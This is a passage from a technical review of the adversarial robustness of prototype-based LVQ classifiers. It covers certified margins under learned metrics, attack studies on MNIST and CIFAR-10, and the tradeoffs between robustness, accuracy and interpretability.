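Let class A have a prototype at (0, 0) and class B one at (4, 0.4), and let the input lie exactly at A. Suppose training has produced an Ω that multiplies the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 10, written diag(0.1, 10). (Rescaling it to GMLVQ's usual size would not change any decision.) Here is how the classifier compares with one that uses Euclidean distance:

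| | Euclidean classifier | GMLVQ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the input to A | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the input to B | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Hypothesis margin | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Smallest Euclidean change that reaches the border | 2.01 | 0.202 |

The prototypes differ by 4 on the first feature and by 0.4 on the second. Multiplying by Ω changes these differences to 0.4 and 4, so the distance between the prototypes stays the same. But the second feature now accounts for almost all of that distance, and small changes to it are multiplied by ten.

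Raising the second feature by 0.202 moves the input to (0, 0.202), where its learned distance to each prototype is 2.02. Any further increase changes the answer to B, even though the input at this point is still about twenty times closer to A than to B in Euclidean distance (0.202 versus 4.005).

The margin certificate is still correct. It covers changes whose learned length ‖Ωδ‖ is below 2.01, and this change has a learned length of 2.02. To turn the certificate into one for Euclidean changes, we need the largest singular value of Ω, written σ, which is the largest factor by which Ω can stretch any vector. For a diagonal matrix, it is the largest entry, ignoring signs. With m for the learned-metric margin, the argument has three steps:

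1. The decision cannot change while ‖Ωδ‖ < m.
2. By the definition of σ, ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ σ‖δ‖.
3. The decision therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ < m/σ.

The Euclidean robust radius is thus at least m/σ. In the example this gives 2.01/10, or 0.201, just below the true value.

A learned margin m gives no guarantee against Euclidean attacks unless σ is also known, because doubling every entry of Ω doubles both m and σ but leaves all decisions unchanged. Under GMLVQ's usual scaling, a square Ω for n features has a σ between 1/√n, when Ω treats all directions alike, and 1, when only one direction remains. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, the same learned margin can therefore certify a radius 28 times larger in the first case than in the second. A collapse of Ω shrinks the certified radius unless the learned margin grows enough to compensate.

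The bound can also be much too cautious, because a large singular value reduces robustness only if the prototypes differ in the direction that Ω stretches. If A and the input are both at (0, 0), B is at (0, 4) and Ω is diag(10, 1), then the margin is 2 and σ is 10, so the bound is 0.2. But changing the first feature adds the same amount to the squared distance from each prototype, so only the second feature affects which prototype is closer, and the true radius is 2.

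The hyperplane formula gives the exact value once Ω is included. After a change δ, the squared learned distances to both prototypes contain the same term ‖Ωδ‖², which cancels as ‖δ‖² does for Euclidean distance. The border is therefore still a hyperplane, although it is no longer perpendicular to the line between the prototypes. For one prototype of each class, the robust radius is

r = (‖Ω(x - w-)‖² - ‖Ω(x - w+)‖²) / (2 ‖ΩᵀΩ(w- - w+)‖\*)

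The star again denotes the dual of the norm that measures the attack. In the first example, the numerator is 16.16 and ΩᵀΩ(w- - w+) is (0.04, 40), so r is 16.16/80, or 0.202. This vector also gives the direction of the best ℓ2 attack, which changes almost only the second feature.

*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) each derive this formula for ℓ2 attacks. With several prototypes per class, the conditions on δ are still linear, so quadratic programs give the exact radius, as they do for Euclidean distance. Some versions of GMLVQ learn a separate Ω for each prototype. The two ‖Ωδ‖² terms then differ, so the borders become curved and the formula no longer applies. Dividing the margin by the largest singular value among all the matrices still gives a valid bound.

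### Changes that Ω erases

The opposite failure occurs when a classifier ignores changes that should matter. If Ω maps a change to zero, the distances to all prototypes stay the same, and so does the decision, however large the change is.

With Ω = diag(0.1, 10), the first feature comes close to this. An attacker who can alter only that feature must raise it by 202 to change the label, a thousand times the change needed in the second feature. The input (4, 0) is therefore still labeled A, although its Euclidean distance is 4 to A and only 0.4 to B. If Ω were diag(0, 10), no change to the first feature could change the label.

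This is useful if the first feature is irrelevant, such as the serial number of a measuring device. If the feature matters, the classifier will miss real differences between inputs. An Ω that kept only one direction of an MNIST image would ignore changes in the 783 dimensions perpendicular to it. Someone could then redraw much of the image, within the limits on pixel values, without changing the classification.

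The usual measurements, robust accuracy and clean accuracy, are unlikely to reveal the problem. Robust accuracy is measured on changes small enough that the correct answer should stay the same, so an unchanged answer counts as a success. Clean accuracy can stay high if the erased features are correlated with the ones that Ω keeps, as some blood markers are.

### The 2019 attacks on MNIST

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by attacking GLVQ, GMLVQ and generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ), whose prototypes are flat subspaces. They trained a small and a large version of each. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, and a network that its developers had trained on adversarial examples with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3.

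The team used nine attacks. Five use the classifier's gradients: the fast gradient sign method, its ℓ2-norm version, two methods that take many small steps, and DeepFool. The other four treat the classifier as a black box. They blur the image, add salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), alter individual pixels, or search along the border between classes.

For each norm and each of the 10,000 test images, the team kept the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. The table shows the median size of these changes. The last column shows how many pixels an attacker had to alter, regardless of how much each one changed.

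| Classifier | Prototypes per digit | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 1.5 | 0.11 | 22 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 2.1 | 0.19 | 32 |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3 |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93% | 0.6 | 0.04 | 6 |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95% | 2.1 | 0.17 | 34 |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97% | 2.2 | 0.19 | 35 |
| Ordinary network | none | 99% | 1.5 | 0.12 | 19 |
| Network trained on attacks | none | 99% | 1.5 | 0.38 | 4 |

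With one prototype per digit, learning Ω raised clean accuracy from 83% to 88% but cut the median size of an ℓ2 attack to a third. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 is the same size as changing a single pixel by half its range. Under ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, both GMLVQ versions kept only 3% accuracy, compared with 50% for the ordinary network. Adding prototypes helped somewhat, but even the larger GMLVQ was far easier to fool than the smallest GLVQ.

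GMLVQ's sensitivity depended on how the image was changed. Blurring had to change an image by more than 6 in the ℓ2 norm before the median image was misclassified, nearly as much as for the other models. But salt-and-pepper noise on only 8 pixels was enough for GMLVQ with one prototype per digit, compared with 126 pixels for GLVQ and 65 for the ordinary network. GMLVQ is probably sensitive to fine patterns of individual pixels, which blurring smooths away. This sensitivity also means that an attacker may not need to know the classifier's parameters.

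Attacks give only upper bounds on the robust radius, and these results used attacks available by 2019. This hardly matters for GMLVQ, since each successful attack proves that a small change is enough to alter the prediction, and a better attack could only find smaller ones. The favourable results for GLVQ and GTLVQ were less certain, though a later exact calculation by Voráček and Hein for a similar classifier supports the GLVQ result.

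GLVQ with one prototype per digit only matched the ordinary network at 1.5, so prototypes with a fixed Euclidean distance were not enough to make a classifier unusually robust. GLVQ would look somewhat better on correctly classified images alone, because the team counted a misclassified image as needing a change of zero. This GLVQ model misclassified 17% of images, and the network misclassified 1%.

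The study also used only one data set, so it cannot show how often learning Ω causes such damage on other data. The team suspected that Ω had collapsed to few directions but did not report its singular values. Its GMLVQ models were trained without a penalty against collapse, and an Ω trained with one might have done much better.

### Is GMLVQ fragile, or is the Euclidean norm the wrong test?

In 2019, Saralajew's team concluded that a large margin protects a classifier only if training enlarges it in the space where the attacker works. Saralajew and colleagues reinterpreted the result a year later. Their certificate covers GMLVQ in its own seminorm, ‖Ωδ‖, so they wrote that such classifiers "might seem to be non-robust" in common tests, which use other norms.

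When features have different units, the Euclidean robust radius depends partly on the choice of units. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting a blood marker in milligrams instead of grams. Every value becomes 1,000 times larger, and dividing the corresponding column of Ω by 1,000 leaves all decisions unchanged. But the radius can grow by up to a factor of 1,000.

However, using Ω to define the norm makes the test circular. In the example with diag(0.1, 10), a change of 0.202 counts as large only because Ω multiplies the second feature by ten. A threat model based on ‖Ωδ‖ would therefore exclude the changes to which Ω makes the classifier most sensitive, even though an attacker or a faulty instrument could still produce them.

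The norm should instead be based on which changes are likely or possible. Yang and colleagues allow for this by letting the set of permitted changes be an ellipsoid, which can be longer in some directions than in others. Suppose the typical measurement error is 10 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. In units of typical error, the smallest change that alters the decision is then 2.01, the same as the learned margin, so Ω happens to provide the right scale and the classifier is fairly robust. If the typical error is 1 for both features, a change of a fifth of the typical error is enough to alter the decision, which makes the same classifier almost useless.

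A Euclidean test is easier to justify for images, because all pixels have the same units and range, and an attacker who can alter one pixel can usually alter another as easily. GMLVQ's weakness on MNIST is therefore real, even if the ℓ2 norm is only a rough measure of what people notice. For a classifier of steroid profiles, a sensible test would start from the laboratory's measurement error for each steroid, including any errors that affect several steroids at once.

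### Limiting what Ω can stretch

GTLVQ avoids the problem by restricting the learned distance. Each of its prototypes consists of a central point t and a matrix B whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The point of this subspace closest to x is t + BBᵀ(x - t), so the distance is

‖(I - BBᵀ)(x - t)‖

The matrix I - BBᵀ is an orthogonal projection. It removes the part of a difference that lies along the columns of B and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if t is (0, 0) and B contains only the direction of the first feature, the point (3, 2) is at distance 2. Its singular values are all 0 or 1, so the projection never lengthens a difference, and the margin is a Euclidean certificate without any division.

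GTLVQ is therefore GMLVQ with a separate Ω for each prototype, where every Ω must be an orthogonal projection. Its results on MNIST suggest that learning a distance does not have to make a classifier fragile. In the 2019 study, the distance to each prototype excluded 12 directions and gave the other 772 full weight. The excluded directions differ between prototypes, so a change that does not affect the distance to one prototype can still affect the distance to another.

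The restriction makes GTLVQ less interpretable because it cannot learn to give one feature twice the weight of another. It therefore lacks the kind of relevance matrix that helped researchers find markers for adrenal tumours.

Wang and colleagues kept a freely adjustable matrix and instead trained it for robustness. They worked with nearest-neighbour classifiers, but the learned distance has the same form as in GMLVQ. Their method, adversarially robust metric learning (ARML), starts with Euclidean distance. For each training example, it picks a nearby example of the same class and one of another class. It then computes, with the exact formula, the smallest ℓ2 change that would bring the training example closer to the other-class example than to the same-class one, and adjusts the matrix to make that change larger.

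They compared ARML with several methods that learn a distance without regard to attacks. One is large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), which, like GMLVQ, enlarges a margin in the transformed space. Another is neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), which maximizes a smoothed version of nearest-neighbour accuracy. Each entry below gives clean accuracy followed by exact robust accuracy:

| Data | ℓ2 change up to | Euclidean | LMNN | NCA | ARML |
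|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.0 | 96.7%, 72.6% | 96.8%, 0.1% | 97.5%, 54.8% | 97.6%, 77.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 1.0 | 85.5%, 39.4% | 85.8%, 0.9% | 88.4%, 16.6% | 87.3%, 43.2% |
| USPS digits | 1.0 | 95.5%, 41.5% | 95.4%, 0.0% | 94.4%, 11.2% | 95.7%, 43.5% |
| Pendigits | 0.2 | 96.8%, 65.3% | 97.1%, 43.0% | 96.6%, 41.4% | 97.2%, 65.6% |
| Satimage | 0.15 | 89.2%, 35.8% | 90.8%, 33.5% | 89.7%, 29.0% | 90.5%, 39.5% |
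| Splice | 0.2 | 68.0%, 32.3% | 81.0%, 46.7% | 87.0%, 59.6% | 87.0%, 63.0% |

These results broaden the case against unrestricted learned distances because they cover six data sets and don't depend on the strength of an attack. On MNIST, LMNN had almost the same clean accuracy as Euclidean distance but lost nearly all its robustness. Splice is an exception because Euclidean distance was so inaccurate there that even LMNN and NCA improved robust accuracy by classifying many more clean examples correctly.

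ARML had the highest robust accuracy in every row, and its clean accuracy was the best or close to it. Its lead over Euclidean distance was large only on Splice and small on most of the other datasets, such as MNIST (5 points) and Pendigits (0.3 points). Training for robustness therefore mainly prevented the loss of robustness that a learned distance can cause.

ARML is practical to train, taking about 11 seconds on USPS with a graphics processor. It is close to Voráček and Hein's later training on the pairwise bound, but it changes the distance and leaves the stored examples where they are. The same formula applies to GMLVQ, so one could in principle train the distance and the prototypes together, but neither experiment tested this.

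Yang and colleagues took a milder approach by adding a penalty to LMNN for every training example whose Euclidean radius is below a chosen value. On a subset of MNIST with 2,000 training images, this raised the average radius from 0.153 to 0.223 and clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%. (The radii are on a different scale from those in the 2019 attack study.) Under random noise with an average length of 0.294, accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 88.4% for ordinary LMNN. On recordings of spoken letters, the average radius grew only from 0.110 to 0.125.

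In the same experiment, a version of LMNN with a penalty that encourages Ω to keep fewer directions had an average radius of 0.222 on the MNIST subset, almost as large as with the robustness penalty. This suggests that keeping few directions does not by itself make a classifier fragile. The result is compatible with the theory, because the radius depends on how far the remaining directions separate the classes compared with how strongly Ω stretches them, and discarding directions can sometimes improve that balance.

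### Keeping the eigenvalues balanced

In 2010, Schneider and colleagues proposed a different penalty for GMLVQ, which stops Ω from discarding directions. It uses the determinant of the relevance matrix ΩᵀΩ, which is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. These are the squared singular values of Ω and are usually scaled to add up to 1. For two features, eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 give a determinant of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.01. Training subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of the determinant from the loss. The logarithm falls without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero, so the penalty prevents a complete collapse. When Ω has fewer rows than there are features, the method balances only the directions that Ω can keep.

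The strength of the penalty determines how far GMLVQ may depart from Euclidean distance. A very strong penalty makes all eigenvalues equal, so the learned distance becomes a multiple of Euclidean distance. A moderate penalty improved accuracy on new data slightly, to 76.6%, for the diabetes records and by about two percentage points for images of capital letters. Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy, so developers have to tune it. The penalty also requires inverting a matrix at each training step, which is slow for data with many features.

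Schneider's team wanted better accuracy and more stable training, and did not test attacks. Evidence from related methods is mixed. Yang and colleagues added a penalty that includes the same logarithm to LMNN. On breast cancer data, strong random noise reduced ordinary LMNN's accuracy from 97.0% to 92.0%, but the penalized version still reached 96.3%. They attribute this to the penalty keeping the distance close to Euclidean.

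But Wang's team also tested information-theoretic metric learning, which combines this kind of penalty with constraints on which examples should be near or far apart. On MNIST, its robust accuracy was only 7.2% for ℓ2 changes up to 1, compared with 72.6% for Euclidean distance. The penalty can evidently fail if the rest of the training objective opposes it strongly enough. Random noise is also a weaker test than an exact calculation, because noise rarely points straight toward the border.

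### Refusing the close calls

A reject option can rule out the smallest attacks without changing Ω. *Interpretable machine learning with reject option* (Brinkrolf and Hammer, 2018) derives an explicit bound on how much an input must change to alter the answer of an LVQ classifier that may abstain.

A simple bound of this kind follows from the triangle inequality. Let a be the learned distance to the runner-up and b the distance to the winner. Suppose the classifier answers only if the relative similarity, (a² - b²)/(a² + b²), is at least a threshold θ. Since a² + b² is never less than (a + b)²/2, every accepted input satisfies

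a - b ≥ θ(a + b)/2

The sum a + b is also at least g, the smallest learned distance between any two prototypes of different classes. The margin is half of a - b, so it is at least θg/4, and the Euclidean radius is at least θg/(4σ). A developer can calculate this guarantee before the classifier receives any input.

For the prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 0.4) with Ω = diag(0.1, 10), g is 4.02 and σ is 10. A threshold of 0.2 guarantees a radius of only 0.02 for every accepted input. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases the guaranteed radius to 0.08, but the classifier rejects many more inputs. A large singular value weakens this guarantee as much as it weakens the margin certificate.

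Saralajew and colleagues object that Brinkrolf and Hammer's method works only for classifiers with a reject option and offers no general way to train more robust classifiers. Brinkrolf's 2023 dissertation proposes a new rejection scheme meant to make GLVQ models more robust.

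## Whether robustness and interpretability cost accuracy

Learning the distance made GMLVQ more accurate but much easier to fool, which suggests that a classifier must lose some accuracy to become robust. People often combine this claim with two others, that interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones and that simplicity makes models robust. The three claims are independent. A classifier with a few prototypes could be easy to interpret but still inaccurate and easy to fool.

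### An argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. It has two classes, labelled +1 and -1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label for 95% of inputs and has the opposite sign for the rest.
- Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

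Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, because the noise is more than 30 times the signal. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, so a classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η. The attacker can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to -0.03, so that they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The strong feature keeps its sign, since a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into -1. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy then fails as follows:

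1. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. The classifier makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it gets at least four-fifths of this 5% right. It must therefore usually trust the weak features when the two kinds disagree.
2. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and flips its weak features. The result looks exactly like an input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
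3. The classifier trusts the weak features here too, and gives the wrong answer at least 80% of the time.
4. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. Inputs whose strong feature was wrong from the start cannot raise this total.

If a classifier is wrong on a share δ of clean inputs, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy therefore has at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about four or five points here. More training data would not help, because the limit holds even when the exact probabilities are known.

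This theorem applies to LVQ too. If each class has one prototype, placed at the class mean, the weak features dominate the Euclidean distance, so the classifier would be about 99.9% accurate on clean inputs and less than 1% accurate under attack.

However, the argument holds only for data where no robust feature is always right, many weak features together are nearly perfect, and the attacker can move those weak features all the way from one class average to the other.

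Neural networks often lose clean accuracy when developers make them robust. The usual method, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked versions of the training examples. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The same paper constructs a problem in which the best classifier is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy because the training set is finite. Such a drop can therefore have a different cause from the one Tsipras and colleagues describe.

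A shortage of data probably isn't the whole explanation either. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on data sets of different sizes. With few MNIST examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, and it reduced that accuracy only as the training set grew.

### When classes are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether the classes in common image datasets are so close together that accuracy and robustness must conflict. For each training image, they found the image of another class that was closest in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, next to a common attack size.

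| Data | Attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two collections, the figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. An attacker can make two images of different classes identical only if they are at most twice the attack size apart, and none of the images counted here are that close. Even the stronger MNIST attacks, of size 0.3, would need images of two different digits within 0.6 of each other.

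They then proved that such a separation allows perfect accuracy and robustness together. Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier compares each input with every possible member of every class and assigns it the class of the closest one. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This is a nearest prototype classifier with every possible class member as a prototype, and its hypothesis margin is at least r.

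The classes in the earlier argument are not separated in this way, because random noise makes them overlap. The attacker in that argument can also move an input by the full distance between the class averages, while the changes made in the usual attacks on images are several times smaller than the distances in the table.

The reply depends on having every possible class member, which nobody does. The classes in CIFAR-10 are well separated, so a good classifier exists, but that does not mean anyone can learn it from the 50,000 training images. Voráček and Hein found that a nearest-neighbour classifier storing all those images was only 35.7% accurate.

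Neural networks have a similar difficulty staying robust on new data. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. Adding it to one robust training method on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty of robust classification to learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the amount of training data.

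On MNIST, the conflict almost disappears for small attacks. Adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.1 from 59.8% to 97.2%, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. (These are results against one ten-step attack, so true robust accuracy may be lower.)

A recent theorem supports the same point for classifiers whose borders can take any shape. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the two-class classifier that does best under attacks of size ε with the one that does best on clean inputs. Under mild conditions on the data, the distance between their borders is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the clean-input classifier's border is smooth.

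This is reassuring mainly in principle, because the version for finite data requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5n, where n is the number of features. For 784 pixels and an ε of 0.1, that is more than 10 to the power 1,000. Many inputs can also lie between two borders that are close together. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a shift of only 0.06 covers the whole distance between the class averages.

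Both arguments apply to LVQ, but on different data. In the digits and photographs used to test it, the classes are far enough apart that robustness against the usual attacks need not reduce accuracy. Medical data may be different, because two patients with nearly the same steroid profile can have different tumours. Making a classifier robust could then reduce its accuracy if it combines many weak markers.

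### Is a simple model safer?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that robustness and accuracy may conflict because the classifiers used are too simple, even when a robust and accurate classifier exists. In one example, every feature is either 1 or -1 and matches the label with a probability of 51%. With 40,000 such features, the sum averages 800 for one class and -800 for the other, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign almost always gives the correct label.

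An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse the answer. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier, meaning one with a single flat border, is vulnerable in this problem. Using more features makes the classifier more accurate but also gives the attacker more features to change. Rounding each feature to 1 or -1 before adding removes the attacker's changes completely, but the classifier is then no longer linear.

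Nakkiran's result covers the simplest LVQ models. With two classes, one prototype per class and Euclidean distance, the boundary is the plane midway between the prototypes, so the classifier is linear. A model with more prototypes can round each feature to 1 or -1 if it has a prototype at every combination of 1s and -1s, each labelled by the majority of its features. An altered input is then still closest to the prototype at its original position, so its classification doesn't change. But this takes eight prototypes for three features and 2^40,000 for 40,000 features, which is too many to store or inspect.

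Another result favours large models. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a classifier fits noisy training data almost perfectly with only about as many parameters as training examples, most inputs must lie near its border. Under the paper's assumptions, a large average distance to the border requires roughly as many parameters as training examples times features, which would be 47 million for MNIST. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and better test accuracy.

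The theorem doesn't imply that small LVQ models lack robustness, because they don't fit their training data that closely. A GLVQ classifier with one prototype per digit misclassifies many training images, and may gain some robustness by not fitting the unusual ones. But neither result is a reason to expect a model to be robust merely because it is small.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) seems to suggest the opposite, finding that robustness falls as a classifier's task becomes more complex. Its example compares a classifier that only decides whether a photograph contains a dog with one that also distinguishes cats from aeroplanes, considering only the border between dogs and everything else to keep the comparison fair. Complexity here means the number of distinctions the classifier must learn, and a task with few distinctions can still require a complicated border.

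### What more prototypes do

LVQ is convenient for testing whether robustness costs accuracy, because adding prototypes makes the decision boundary more complex without changing the distance or the training loss. In Saralajew and colleagues' 2019 experiments on MNIST, increasing the number of prototypes per digit from 1 to 128 raised GLVQ's clean accuracy from 83% to 95% and the median size of a successful ℓ2 attack from 1.5 to 2.1.

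Some of the increase in robustness reflects the increase in accuracy, since misclassified images count as zero. But robustness also improved among the images that each model classified correctly. With one prototype per digit, 59% of those images survived attacks of size up to 1.5, compared with 72% with 128 prototypes per digit. GTLVQ also improved when the team went from one prototype per digit to ten, though it started higher and gained less. They concluded that accuracy and robustness are not contradictory goals in principle.

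Geometry plausibly explains this. With one prototype per digit, a single midplane has to separate 4s and 9s of every slant and thickness, so it passes close to some of them. With more prototypes, the border can bend to stay farther from both digits.

Having many prototypes does not by itself make a classifier robust. Using all 60,000 MNIST training images as prototypes gave far less robustness than Voráček and Hein's 4,000 learned prototypes, probably because a few unusual digits can place the decision boundary close to many ordinary ones.

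More learned prototypes can even reduce robustness. For their 2020 models, Saralajew and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 prototypes per class, and kept the GLVQ model with the highest certified accuracy. With Euclidean distance, that model had 256 prototypes per class on MNIST but 128 on CIFAR-10. With ℓ∞ distance, the CIFAR-10 model had only 64. Voráček and Hein later used 800 per class on CIFAR-10, and their model's clean accuracy was just 0.6 points higher than that of the model with 128. Its robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes up to 0.25 was slightly lower, at 36.4% compared with 37.9%.

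On MNIST, accuracy and robustness rose together with more prototypes, but the model became harder to survey. Anyone can look through ten prototype digits in a minute. Looking through 4,000 at ten seconds each would take about 11 hours, and it would be hard to remember what the first thousand looked like.

Accuracy and robustness can still conflict when a developer changes the training loss or the distance instead. On MNIST, RSLVQ and GMLVQ each gained clean accuracy but lost robustness. These results reflect choices about what training should favour, and they don't show that every gain in robustness must reduce accuracy.

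### Photographs

On CIFAR-10, every shallow LVQ model is inaccurate. The table compares the prototype models with certified networks from 2022 and earlier, for input changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.14. The robust accuracies in the first three rows are exact, and the others are lower bounds.

| Classifier | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all training images | 35.7% | 29.7% |
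| GLVQ, 1,280 prototypes | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| Prototypes trained on the pairwise bound, 8,000 | 49.2% | 41.9% |
| GTLVQ, 10 prototypes with 100 directions each | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| Network, local Lipschitz bound | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| Smoothed network | about 82% | about 73% |

An ordinary network in the experiments by Yang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, 34 percentage points higher than even the best LVQ model in the table. Robustness does not explain this gap, because RSLVQ is not robust and is still no more accurate, at 45.3%. Attacks with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 1%. GLVQ keeps 85% of its correct answers under attack, which is similar to the network with the local Lipschitz bound, which keeps between 78% and 91%.

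The most likely cause is again that the distance compares images pixel by pixel. Images of a cat and a dog on the same lawn may be closer to each other than either is to another image of the same kind of animal. Adding prototypes would solve this only if there were enough to cover every combination of pose, colour and background. GTLVQ gains 11 points over GLVQ by letting each prototype vary in 100 directions, but it is no longer easy to interpret, because an inspector would have to make sense of 1,000 images of directions as well as the ten central images.

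Certified networks also lose clean accuracy, and they lose more when they are certified against larger attacks. Among the networks trained with interval bounds for which Saralajew and colleagues collected figures, one certified against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 70.2%. Another, certified against changes of up to 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 49.5% and a certified accuracy of 32.0%. GLVQ had a clean accuracy of 40.7% and a certified accuracy of 20.4% against the same attacks, so both kinds of classifier were poor by ordinary standards.

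In these comparisons, certified networks led LVQ on CIFAR-10 by 17 points for ℓ2 changes up to 0.14, or by 29 points with randomized smoothing. On MNIST, the best prototype classifiers beat the networks with deterministic certificates for ℓ2 changes but trailed them for ℓ∞ changes. Certified networks have continued to improve since 2022, so the gap on CIFAR-10 is probably wider now, and prototype classifiers may have lost their ℓ2 lead on MNIST.

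### Data in tables, and the case for interpretable models

The accuracy gap is much smaller when the features already have a meaning. In the 2020 comparison by Saralajew and colleagues, GLVQ came close to the best of four robust tree methods in certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy also held up:

| Data | Prototypes in total | GLVQ, clean | Most accurate tree method, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
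| Breast cancer | 14 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| RNA sequences | 16 | 92.2% | 93.1% |

The differences in the first two rows amount to one and five test examples. The RNA test set has more than 270,000 examples, so the trees' lead of 0.9 points there is unlikely to be due to chance. On the diabetes data, the most accurate tree method was also the least robust, with a robust accuracy of 59.7% compared with 68.2% for GLVQ. We would expect this if robustness reduces accuracy when classes overlap, but 154 test examples are too few to establish that it does.

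All four competitors were designed to withstand attacks. The comparison includes no boosted trees trained purely for accuracy, and it predates tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. It therefore shows that a few prototypes can match other robust methods on three small tabular datasets with eight to ten features, but not that they match the most accurate methods available today.

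In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case that interpretability and accuracy do not generally conflict. Saralajew and colleagues cite the article in support of prototype models in medicine. Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful features. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, so at least one of them has a good chance of being interpretable. People who understand a model can also find mistakes and improve the data, which may make the final system more accurate.

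The evidence on LVQ mostly supports this for tabular data. Eight prototypes with eight numbers each are easy to read, and on the diabetes data the number of test examples they classified correctly was within five of the most accurate ensemble's. The adrenal tumour study supports the point about understanding, since the markers found using its relevance matrix also made a standard statistical method more accurate.

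The argument does not extend to CIFAR-10. A single pixel of a photograph means almost nothing by itself, so Rudin's condition that features be meaningful does not hold. In these tests, no LVQ classifier that compared pixels reached 60% accuracy.

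## Prototypes in a neural network's feature space: how the guarantee is lost and partly recovered

Comparing images by their pixels gives low accuracy. The usual remedy is to compare embeddings, which are vectors of learned features that a neural network computes from the images. Khan and colleagues reached 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, with a small network of three convolutional layers and one prototype per class. However, an attacker changes pixels, and the hypothesis margin now protects only against changes to the embedding.

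### A large margin that a small change can cross

Write φ(x) for the embedding of an input x. If the prototypes are images that pass through the same network, the margin becomes

m(x) = ½ (‖φ(x) - φ(w-)‖ - ‖φ(x) - φ(w+)‖)

The proof of the certificate still holds, but only for changes to φ(x). How far a change to x moves φ(x) depends on the network.

A network with one input feature and one output feature could compute φ(x) = x + 99 · max(0, x - 1). It returns the input unchanged up to 1, and beyond that its output rises 100 times as fast as the input. If the prototypes have embeddings of 0 for class A and 8 for class B, the border between the classes is at an embedding of 4. The input 0.9 has an embedding of 0.9 and a margin of ½(7.1 - 0.9), or 3.1. But raising the input by only 0.13, to 1.03, moves its embedding to 4, which is on the border. Testing the network very close to 0.9 would not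 reveal this, because the network doesn't stretch distances there.

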